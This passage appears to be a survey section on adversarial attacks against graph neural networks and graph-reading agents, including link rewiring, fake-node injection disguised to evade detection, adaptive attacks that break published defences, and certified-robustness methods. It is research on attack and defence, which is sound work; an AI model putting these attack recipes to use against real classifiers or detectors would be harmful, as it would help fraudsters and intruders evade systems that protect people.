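Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* that adding or deleting even a few links can noticeably change a graph's structure. Their attack, ReWatt, moves links instead. If Ann is a friend of Bob, and Carl is a friend of one of Ann's friends, ReWatt can replace the link Ann–Bob with Ann–Carl. The total number of links stays the same, but Bob has one fewer and Carl one more.

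ReWatt's policy first picks a link, then the end that stays in place, then the new neighbour. The attack has access only to the victim's labels, but it queries the victim after every move and stops as soon as the label changes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for changing the label and $-1/K$ for each move that fails to, where $K$ is the number of moves allowed, so it learns to use few moves.

The attacks targeted GCNs that classify whole graphs from the discussion site Reddit and the film database IMDB. Ma and colleagues allowed RL-S2V two link changes for each ReWatt move, because each move changes two links. The table shows the percentage of graphs whose label changed.

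| Data | ReWatt, 1 move | RL-S2V, 2 changes | ReWatt, 3 moves | RL-S2V, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 12 classes | 14.4 | 9.5 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| Reddit, 5 classes | 9.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| IMDB | 23.0 | 2.0 | 23.3 | 3.3 |

ReWatt is much stronger on IMDB, but the evidence from Reddit is weaker. The five-class Reddit test set had only about 100 graphs, so the gap after one move is four or five graphs, and it disappears after three moves.

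Rewiring left the graphs more intact than adding and deleting links did. On the larger Reddit set, Ma and colleagues took the graphs that ReWatt had attacked successfully and made the same number of additions and deletions on the originals. The graphs had an average of 2.6 components originally, 3.0 after rewiring, and 5.2 after additions and deletions. Restricting ReWatt to friends of friends made it somewhat weaker. With a budget of 3% of the links, it succeeded on 38.7% of the graphs, compared with 42.8% for a version that could connect any two nodes.

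*Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification* (2024) extends step-by-step attacks to graphs with several types of node. The attack first chooses a type, then a node of that type.

### Adding new nodes

Node injection attacks add new nodes, such as fake accounts, without changing existing links or features. The attacker must choose the new nodes' features as well as their links.

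*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced NIPA, a poisoning attack that tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. At each step, its agent picks an injected node, picks another node to link it to, and sets the injected node's label in the training data. With 28 nodes injected into Cora-ML, making these three choices separately gives 2,873 options in total, compared with about 556,000 for a single combined choice. The reward is 1 if the step lowers the accuracy of a classifier that the attacker trains and −1 otherwise, so NIPA still depends on a surrogate and on labelled data.

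On Cora-ML, NIPA cut a GCN's accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0% when the injected nodes equalled 1% of the original ones, and to 69.8% at 10%. At 10%, injected nodes with random links and labels cut accuracy to 75.6%, and NIPA with random labels cut it to 72.1%, so the choice of links contributed somewhat more than the choice of labels on this graph.

*Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced G²A2C, which attacks a trained model without a surrogate by learning directly from the victim's output probabilities. For each target, one network generates a new node's features and another chooses its links. An isolated node has no effect on the victim, so the agent gets a reward only after adding a link. The reward is the resulting rise in the victim's loss, measured against its original prediction, plus a bonus if the prediction changes.

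With one new node and one link per target, G²A2C raised a GCN's error rate from 18.4% to 36.3% on Cora, from 21.9% to 74.1% on PubMed and from 8.5% to 98.7% on a graph of Reddit posts. Cora's features are zeros and ones, while the other two graphs have continuous features, which give the attacker finer control. NIPA raised the error rate on Reddit to only 12.5%, but to 44.2% when Ju and colleagues gave it G²A2C's features. The features clearly matter a great deal, though the test put NIPA at a disadvantage because it was designed for poisoning with many injected nodes. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also limits the attacker to one node and one link, so that the victim's predictions for other nodes stay the same.

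G²A2C did less well in a later comparison. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, tested it alongside their own attack, TIRBA, and a gradient-based attack that uses PGD. TIRBA finds the class to which the victim model gives the second-highest probability for the target, and moves the new node's features towards the average for that class. The table gives a GCN's error rates in percent after the attacker adds one node with one link.

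| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Random | 23.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 62.8 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
| G²A2C | 33.1 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.8 |

PGD beat G²A2C on three of the four graphs, so reinforcement learning does not always produce a stronger attack. On PubMed, even a random node causes most of the damage. TIRBA had the highest error rate on all four graphs, but this is little evidence that planning helps, because the single link had to go to the target and the agent chose only features. Removing the guidance towards the second class weakened TIRBA more than removing either of its other two main components. TIRBA's published formula also produces fractional feature values, whereas G²A2C rounds them to zero or one on graphs like Cora. This extra freedom may explain part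 of TIRBA's lead over G²A2C.

Some attacks on features need no search. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives a formula for the best change to all the nodes' features in a simplified GCN without non-linear functions. Every node's features change in the same direction, which depends only on the model's weights, and by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree, counting self-links. The change is therefore twice as large for a node of degree 16 as for one of degree 4. The attack needs the weights, or those of a similar model, so it does not replace reinforcement learning for an attacker who sees only predictions.

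### Why injected nodes stand out

A new node that resembles its neighbours is hard to detect but does little harm. In the earlier averaging example, where a node and its neighbours had a mean of 0.3, adding a neighbour with a value of 0.3 would leave the mean unchanged. To change the mean, the attacker has to add a neighbour with a different value, which makes the new node easier to detect.

Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, point out two further weaknesses of earlier attacks. NIPA gives each new node the average features of the graph plus random noise. If real features are mostly zeros with a few ones, a node whose features all have values such as −0.7 or 1.3 is easy to spot. Earlier attacks also tended to give all the new nodes the same number of links, which produces an unnatural spike in the degree distribution.

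GANI copies each new node's degree from a randomly chosen real node, capped at twice the average. It picks a class at random and gives the node the features most common in that class. A genetic algorithm chooses the links, using a surrogate to count how many nodes each set of links would cause the model to misclassify. Ties are common, and GANI breaks them in favour of links that most reduce homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that have its label. If a node has three neighbours, all of its own class, adding a fake neighbour from another class lowers its homophily from 1 to 0.75.

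Injecting 5% new nodes this way lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 77.3% on Cora and from 85.4% to 80.8% on Cora-ML. At the same percentage, NIPA had lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to 74.6%. Fang and colleagues did not run NIPA because it had no official code, so the GANI and NIPA results come from separate experiments, and how much the disguise weakens GANI's attack remains uncertain. The disguise is also incomplete. On Cora, about 88% of a typical node's neighbours share its label, and GANI deliberately adds links that break this pattern.

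On many real graphs, the features come from text, such as a profile or a paper's abstract. An attack that outputs a list of numbers may be useless because no readable text produces those numbers. *Intruding with Words* (2024) designs attacks that produce the text itself and finds that they become weaker as the text becomes more readable. Defenders could counter these attacks by converting text to numbers in a different way or by using a language model as the classifier. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) has a language model write the new node's text, with prompts that keep it on a plausible topic but unlike the text of the target's neighbours. The attack uses a similarity measure to estimate how effective an injected node will be, which reduces the need for a surrogate.

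### When the victim is an agent that reads a graph

Some agents take a graph as their observation. A traffic controller can represent roads as nodes, a routing agent can do the same with the computers in a network, and robots in a team can pass messages along the links between them. A false link in the graph can change what such an agent does.

For example, a controller might give a green light to one of two roads at a junction. Each node is a road, its feature is the number of cars on that road, and each link joins a road to one that feeds it. With $W_3 = 1$ and $W_4 = 0.5$, two rounds of the structure2vec update give each road its own count plus half the count on the roads linked to it. In this example, the Q-value for giving a road the green light equals this number.

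| Road | Cars waiting | Cars on the feeder road | Q-value | Q-value without the north road's link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| East | 7 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

With the correct map, the controller gives the north road the green light. If an attacker deletes the link between the north road and its feeder, the controller switches to the east road, although every car count is still accurate. The eight cars on the feeder then join the six already waiting at the north road's red light. Deleting the east road's link would not change the decision, because it would only increase the north road's lead. If the attacker physically closed the feeder instead, those eight cars would never arrive, and choosing the east road would be correct.

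The same mechanism applies to routing agents and teams of robots. A false link can make a routing agent mistake a dead end for a shortcut. In a team of robots, it can bring an outsider's message into one robot's calculation, and a second round of messages carries the effect to that robot's neighbours. A corrupted team member could do similar harm without changing any links.

An attacker could train a method like RL-S2V against such an agent, using the agent's lost reward as the method's own reward. The attacker would have to plan further ahead, because a false link that stays in the map can mislead the agent at every step. The experiments on RL-S2V, ReWatt and the injection attacks all attacked classifiers, so their success rates don't show how much return an agent would lose. For example, a traffic-light controller that gives the wrong road a green light for ten seconds may lose almost no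 return if it corrects the mistake at the next change.

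## Defences for graph networks

Attacks on graph networks often add links between dissimilar nodes, and the best-known early defences tried to find such links and remove or weaken them. Later designs limit the influence of unusual neighbours, constrain the network's weights, or train the network on attacked graphs. Many of these defences looked effective until researchers designed attacks that took account of how they worked.

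### Cleaning the graph before training

Jaccard-GCN deletes every link between nodes whose features overlap too little, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. The Jaccard similarity of two nodes is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one paper's abstract contains "graph", "attack" and "network" and another's contains "graph", "kernel" and "network", they share two words out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. A paper whose abstract has none of these words has a similarity of 0 to both, so the defence would delete any link between it and either of them.

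SVD-GCN filters the graph using only its links, not the node features. It uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the adjacency matrix into simple patterns, ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest, because Nettack's changes mainly affect the weaker ones. For example, a graph might have two groups of ten nodes, in which every node links to itself and to the rest of its group, and an attacker might add one false link between the groups. Keeping the two strongest patterns shrinks the false link's entry in the matrix from 1 to about 0.19, while the entries for real links stay close to 1.

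### Learning a corrected graph

Pro-GNN corrects the graph while it trains the classifier. It treats the links as adjustable weights $S$ and updates them in turn with the network's parameters $\theta$. Leaving out a correction for node degree, it minimises

$$\|A-S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\|x_i-x_j\|^2 + \eta L_{\text{train}}(\theta, S)$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the observed graph $A$. The second favours few links, and the third, the sum of the singular values, favours a matrix that a few patterns can describe. The fourth penalises links between nodes with different features $x_i$ and $x_j$, and the last is the classifier's ordinary loss. With only the first and fourth terms and $\lambda = 1$, a link's weight falls to 0.9 if the squared distance between its nodes' features is 0.4, and to 0.2 if it is 3.2.

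### Changing how a node combines its neighbours

GNNGuard leaves the graph unchanged but weights each neighbour by how similar its representation is to the node's, and drops the least similar ones. In the earlier averaging example, a false neighbour with a value of −1.0 lowered a node's mean from 0.3 to −0.025 and changed its label. With weights of 1 for the node itself, 0.8 and 0.7 for its real neighbours, and 0.1 for the false one, the mean is 0.24 and the node keeps its original label.

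Other defences replace the mean with a statistic that outliers affect less. The soft medoid favours the neighbours with the smallest total distance to all the others. The soft median, a later variant, first finds the ordinary median $m$ of each feature, then averages the neighbours' features $f_j$ with weights that shrink with distance from it:

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j e^{-\beta\|f_j-m\|} f_j$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the weights. The exact median involves sorting, which is hard to combine with gradient-based training, whereas the weighted average has useful gradients. In the same example, the median is 0.25, and the soft median with $\beta = 2$ is also about 0.25.

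### What happened when attackers knew the defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by type and picked seven before running any experiments. They chose Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, the soft median, RGCN (which represents nodes as probability distributions) and GRAND (which blanks out random features during training). They retuned each defence for robustness because many did poorly with their published settings.

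Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar nodes. An attacker who knows this can search among the links that the defence would keep. Breaking Jaccard-GCN with a first version of such an attack took about half an hour.

SVD-GCN took three days. Nettack wastes its budget on links that the approximation filters out, and gradients computed through the decomposition are too unstable to follow. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore separated the clean matrix $A$ from the attacker's changes $\delta A$ and replaced the low-rank approximation (LRA) of the altered graph with a simpler expression:

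$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A) \;\approx\; \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ \text{Weight}(A)$$

Here $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the weights estimate how well each new link fits the strong patterns and therefore how well it survives the filter. The expression has stable gradients, which guide the attack towards links that survive. Links to well-connected nodes worked particularly well. For example, two patterns fully describe a network of one hub linked to twenty nodes, and two are still enough after the hub gains a 21st link, so the filter would keep that link in full. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the links reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, but it did much less damage.

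Attacking Pro-GNN required several fixes at once. The first attacks worked only if the victim trained from the same random starting point as the attacker's copy, so later attacks used a set of copies with different starting points. The copies omitted the low-rank term because it made training very slow, and one of the attacks started from changes that had already worked against a plain GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the defences by plotting accuracy against the number of changed links. For attacks on the whole graph, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links, because below that accuracy the operator would do better to discard the graph. Across all the settings, the adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust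 as one. GRAND and the soft median kept some advantage in some settings. Deleting links was disproportionately effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median. For GNNGuard and the soft median, this may be because a node can give a false neighbour less weight but can't recover a missing one.

A defence that fails against these white-box attacks can still stop a less informed attacker. Ngo and colleagues tried one-link attacks on Cora that weren't designed around the defence. Even when the models trained on the altered graph, these attacks fooled GNNGuard on at most 10.3% of targets, compared with up to 33.5% for a GCN. But a defender who relies on this assumes that the attacker won't learn which filter is in use.

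### Capping the pull of distant neighbours

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that the soft median and two similar designs resisted attacks better than the other defences but still collapsed under large ones because of a bias that accumulates. In the averaging example, the node and its real neighbours have a median of 0.3. One false neighbour at −1.0 lowers it to 0.25, a second to 0.2 and a third to −0.4.

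Their design, RUNG, adjusts the nodes' representations to reduce a penalty on the difference $y$ between linked nodes, while keeping each node near its own starting features. The penalty stops growing at a threshold $c$:

$$\rho(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2c} & y < c \\[4pt] \dfrac{c}{2} & y \ge c \end{cases}$$

A neighbour at distance $y$ has weight $\max(0,\, 1/y - 1/c)$, where $c$ is the threshold. With $c = 1$, a neighbour at distance 0.1 gets a weight of 9, one at 0.5 gets 1, and one at 1 or more gets 0. Additional false neighbours beyond the threshold therefore have no influence.

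The table gives the percentage of target nodes on Cora-ML that each model classified correctly under an adaptive PGD attack. Budgets are relative to the target's number of links.

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without links | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
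| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

RUNG performs far better than the other graph networks, but at attack budgets of 50% and above it does no better than the classifier that ignores links. Under heavy attack it seems to fall back on the node features, which is still reasonable behaviour.

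A gradient attack on RUNG might overlook links that would do harm, because a link with zero weight also has a zero gradient. Hou and colleagues also attacked RUNG with changes computed on each of the other models, which all did less damage than the adaptive attack. This makes a large hidden weakness less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Constraining the weights

The defences so far deal with false links. An attacker can also alter features, and Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, address this by limiting how much the network can amplify a change. They define a model's expected vulnerability as the probability that a random change within the budget $\epsilon$ moves its output by more than $\sigma$:

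$$\text{Adv}_\epsilon[f] = P\left[\|f(\tilde{G},\tilde{X}) - f(G,X)\| > \sigma\right]$$

For changes to the features of a GCN with $L$ layers, they derive an upper limit of

$$\frac{\epsilon\, w_G}{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{L} \|W^{(i)}\|$$

where $w_G$ measures how widely the graph spreads a change from one node. If the two layers of a GCN have weight matrices with norms of 3 and 2, the product is 6, and bringing both norms down to 1 makes the limit six times lower.

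The GCORN model pushes each weight matrix towards an orthonormal matrix, which can't lengthen any vector it multiplies. During every forward pass, it repeatedly replaces $W$ with $W\left(I + \frac{1}{2}(I - W^{\top}W)\right)$, or uses a more precise version of this formula. For a single weight of 0.8, this gives 0.944, then 0.995, approaching 1. The computation this adds doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

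Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate vulnerability by sampling random changes, which is a weak test of security because random changes do far less harm than chosen ones. The tests with real attacks are more informative. On Cora, a PGD attack on the features reduced a GCN's accuracy to 54.1% and GCORN's to 71.1%. GCORN also had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 tests with altered links, but on PubMed under Metattack it reached only 71.8%, compared with 84.8% for GNNGuard. Metattack computes its changes on a surrogate model without accounting for either defence, so an adaptive attack could produce a different ranking.

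### Adversarial training and the memorised graph

Adversarial training works for images, but its early successes on graphs were partly an artefact of how it was tested. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that the usual tests are transductive, meaning the model sees the clean test nodes and their links during training. A program could therefore store the clean graph and classify that whenever it receives an altered version. No attack would change its accuracy, but it would be useless on a graph that changes for legitimate reasons.

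Xu and colleagues combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes of the clean graph and a second model learns from those labels. Gosch and colleagues later tested the two separately and found that most of the robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could even make a GCN less robust. When they used both on GPRGNN, a more flexible network, it kept almost the same accuracy on Cora under severe attacks because it had memorised which label went with which features.

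They therefore kept the validation and test nodes out of the training graph. They also kept GPRGNN, which can learn how far to trust the links. It first computes scores $H$ from each node's own features, then mixes them over the graph:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} a_k \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

The learned coefficient $a_k$ sets the influence of nodes $k$ links away. If every coefficient except $a_0$ is zero, the model ignores the graph. In one small example, GPRGNN learned to ignore the graph almost completely when the attack used in training could rewire whole neighbourhoods. Gosch and colleagues therefore built LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also limits the changes at each node, usually to half the number of its links. It considers candidate changes from most to least harmful and accepts each one only if the total budget and the budgets of both affected nodes allow it.

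The table shows accuracy on Citeseer when adaptive attacks could change a number of links equal to a quarter of the test nodes' links. Both adversarially trained models used LR-BCD attacks in training.

| Model | Training | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft median | Ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
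| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

Combining the flexible network with adversarial training beats the soft median by more than eight points under both attacks, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Neither component accounts for the result alone. This is some of the best evidence for any graph defence, because the attacks were adaptive and the model could not have memorised the test graph.

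*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies adversarial training to a practical task by training an intrusion detector on mildly altered graphs of network traffic. The training raised the average detection rate from 2.7% to 92.6% for machines infected by the Menti botnet that disguised themselves by opening harmless connections to random targets. An attacker who chose the connections carefully might still evade detection more often.

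The inner search for the worst attack is usually the expensive part of adversarial training. Mafi and colleagues avoid it with their separation principle, the formula that gives the worst feature change $\Delta$ for a simplified GCN from node degrees and model weights. Their training method, SepAT, recomputes $\Delta$ at each step and adds a penalty for any shift it causes in the outputs for the labelled nodes $V_L$:

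$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_L|}\sum_{u \in V_L}\left(\|f(X+\Delta)_u - f(X)_u\|^2 + \|f(X-\Delta)_u - f(X)_u\|^2\right)$$

It tries both signs because a real GCN's non-linear steps respond differently to $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$. Shrinking all the weights would not help. If the right class leads by 4 and the attack moves the scores by 6, halving the weights gives a lead of 2 and a shift of 3, so the label still flips. This objection applies less to GCORN, because it evens out how strongly the weights stretch different directions instead of scaling all the weights down.

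Against the attack from the same formula, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. Clean accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 2.2 points. Mafi and colleagues did not test SepAT against attacks in other directions, which an attacker who knew about the defence would try first.

### Graphs where linked nodes differ

Jaccard-GCN, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard all assume that linked nodes resemble each other, but in some graphs linked nodes normally differ. Fraudsters, for example, may deal mostly with honest customers. A similarity filter on such a graph deletes the genuine links, which carry the evidence of fraud, and keeps the false ones. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks tend to reverse a graph's usual pattern, so where linked nodes normally differ, attacks add links between similar nodes.

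GJDNet instead compares each neighbour with the rest of the neighbourhood. It projects the features into several smaller spaces, three in the main tests, and measures the similarity between linked nodes in each. It then ignores any neighbour whose similarity is too far above or below the typical value, which is the mean, or the median if a few unusually low similarities pull the mean below it. For example, if a node's similarities to its neighbours are −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 and 0.9, the mean is −0.15 and the median is −0.45, so GJDNet uses the mean. With a tolerance of 0.9, it drops the fourth neighbour, which a Jaccard-style filter would have been least likely to remove. GJDNet also draws a sphere around each class in the space of representations and can leave a node unclassified if it lies outside all of them.

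The next table compares accuracy before and after a global attack that changed 25% of the links. Texas is a graph of 183 nodes in which linked nodes usually belong to different classes. PubMed is a citation network in which linked nodes usually belong to the same class. SimPGCN is an earlier defence that also connects nodes with similar features.

| Model | Texas: clean | Attacked | PubMed: clean | Attacked |
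|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.4 | 41.6 | 85.9 | 62.5 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 55.0 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 62.7 |
| SVD-GCN | 49.4 | 41.7 | 85.7 | 62.9 |
| SimPGCN | 58.3 | 53.8 | 87.5 | 77.1 |
| GJDNet | 66.7 | 60.5 | 88.2 | 68.0 |

On Texas, Jaccard-GCN loses 10 points of accuracy to the attack and the undefended GCN loses 5, as expected from the argument about similarity. Jaccard-GCN is still more accurate after the attack because it starts higher. This may be because a GCN gains little from averaging over neighbours of other classes. GJDNet is the most accurate on Texas throughout, but it loses 6 points, slightly more than the GCN, so its lead comes from classifying such graphs better and not from losing less under attack. Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet against this global attack, Nettack and random changes, none of them tailored to it, and did not compare it with RUNG or with adversarially trained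 GPRGNN.

Adversarial training does not assume that linked nodes are similar. On Squirrel, another graph whose linked nodes tend to differ, Gosch and colleagues found that an adaptive LR-BCD attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 42.0% to 15.8%, but cut an adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy only from 37.8% to 33.8%.

### Language models on graphs with text

When nodes carry text, a language model can compute their features or classify them. The systems tested so far were designed mainly for accuracy, but some also resist attacks. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tested graph networks that use language-model features against MAYA, an attack that rewrites text. With three methods of computing the features, TAPE, SimTeg and E5-Large, the classes stayed well separated after the rewriting, so few nodes moved into the wrong class. Features from a fourth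 method, ModernBert, separated the classes poorly and were more vulnerable.

*TrustGLM* (2025) examined language models that take in both text and graph structure, and found that those relying more on text were easier to mislead with altered wording. One text attack succeeded against GraphTranslator, which makes more use of the graph, in 24% of attempts on Cora and 15% on a product graph. Attacks on links, including targeted ones such as Nettack, tended to do more damage to systems that depend on the structure. GraphPrompter lost only about 1% of its accuracy on a product graph under a global PR-BCD attack, while other systems lost much more.

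## Guarantees that bound what an attack can do

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction or push the return below a stated value. Exact proofs are usually infeasible for large neural networks, so the most widely used method certifies a noisy version of a network instead.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard form of this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often each answer appears.

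Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that the network gives the top answer on a noisy copy. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $\delta$ (the square root of the summed squared changes), the probability of the top answer is still at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \delta/\sigma\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof looks for the network with the same $p$ that an attack would hurt most. This network gives the top answer on one side of a flat boundary and another answer on the other side, and the attacker pushes straight towards the boundary. The top answer beats all the others combined as long as its probability exceeds one half, which gives a certified radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

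With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p$ at least 0.9, the radius is $0.2 \times 1.28$, or about 0.26. That is a small budget for an image. If an attacker spreads it evenly over the 28,224 numbers that an Atari agent receives, each number can change by 0.0015, less than half a brightness level. More noise helps only if the network can still classify the noisy copies. If doubling the noise to 0.4 cuts $p$ to 0.7, the radius shrinks to 0.21.

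The defender has to estimate the true $p$ by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all give the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.30. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.64. A large radius therefore takes thousands of runs of the network, and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong.

### Attackers who adapt from step to step

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows that the proof used for images fails when a whole episode is treated as one long input, because the attacker can adapt to the noise. In a two-step episode, the noise in the first observation can affect the agent's first action, which the attacker sees. The attacker can then raise the second observation if the first noise value was positive and lower it if it was negative. This shifts different noisy inputs in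 different directions, whereas an attack on an image shifts them all in the same direction. The resulting distribution is no longer a shifted Gaussian, which the proof requires.

Their defence, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the agent acts on it. To repair the proof, they first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then show that the worst case is no worse than a simple attack that spends the entire budget on one number in the first observation. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the size of the remaining budget matters. The simple attack is an ordinary shift, and the earlier formula applies again. If the return reaches some threshold with probability $p$ without an attack, then under attack it does so with probability at least

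$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\right), \qquad B = \sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2}$$

The attacker may divide the budget $B$ between steps in any way. Individual actions may change, because the guarantee covers only the return.

To bound the average return, the defender applies the formula to many thresholds and adds up the results. Suppose an agent always earns at least 0, earns at least 100 with probability 0.99 and earns at least 200 with probability 0.9. With $B = \sigma$, an attack can lower these probabilities to 0.91 and 0.61 at worst, so the average return is at least $100 \times 0.91 + 100 \times 0.61 = 152$. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead bounds the average directly by optimisation.

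Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy episodes for each certificate, which takes almost four hours for Freeway at their reported speed. The defence doesn't slow the agent itself, because the agent uses only one noisy copy of the observation per step.

The certified return falls quickly as the budget grows, even for a perfect agent. In Cartpole, an agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200 steps. The table shows the return the method would certify, with 95% confidence, for an agent that scored 200 in all 10,000 episodes with noise of 0.2.

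| Attacker's total budget | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified average return | 197 | 175 | 112 | 39 | 6 |

On Cartpole and a one-rally version of Pong, undefended agents did worse under an actual attack than the certified minimum for smoothed agents, so the certificates are strong enough to be useful there. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than this minimum, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose or their attack was weak. They also constructed a one-step game in which an attacker can lower the agent's performance exactly to the bound, so no tighter bound can hold for every task.

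The bound can still be very loose for a particular task. On a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points, the certificate was useless. The proof also covers tasks in which one early mistake ruins everything afterwards, whereas each rally in Pong is nearly independent of the earlier ones. Suppose an agent wins 95% of rallies and $\sigma = 0.2$. An attacker limited to a perturbation of size 0.2 in a single rally can't push the agent's chance of winning that rally below 74%. Applying a perturbation of that size in each of 25 rallies takes a total budget of 1.0, and the formula then guarantees almost nothing.

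### Certifying each action

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies individual actions as well as returns. Its smoothed agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation. A formula like the one for classifiers then gives the radius around an observation within which the best action can't change. On Pong, this radius rises and falls as the ball travels back and forth.

CROP certifies the return by working out every action that an attack of a given size could induce at each step, following all the resulting episodes, and taking the lowest return among them. This requires a deterministic environment, and the number of episodes can become very large. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a faster estimate that follows only one of the possible actions at each step, the one the agent rates worst, but this greedy search can miss a more damaging sequence of actions.

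For some agents, CROP's bound on the return matched the result of a PGD attack over a wide range of attack sizes, so no attack of those sizes could have done more damage. Other agents had the same return as each other under PGD but very different certificates. On Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small attacks.

CROP's radius for single actions depends on the range of values that the Q-network can output, which CROP estimates from sampled episodes. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, point out that the true range may be wider, which would make the certified radius too large. In their example, the radius is 0.086 if Q-values lie between −3.5 and 3.5 but only 0.007 if they lie between −10 and 10. Their own agent, S-DQN, instead uses the fraction of times each action has the highest Q-value. This fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so there is no range to estimate.

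### Lost performance and how to recover it

Smoothed agents can play badly if developers add the noise only after training. S-DQN puts a denoiser, trained to recover the clean observation, in front of the Q-network. The table gives average scores on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, scaled so that an ordinary DQN agent scores 1 without an attack. The column headings give the maximum change per pixel. Sun and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents with stronger versions of PGD and PA-AD that take the noise into account.

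| Agent | No attack | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.05 | PA-AD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| RADIAL with noise added after training | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| S-DQN | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

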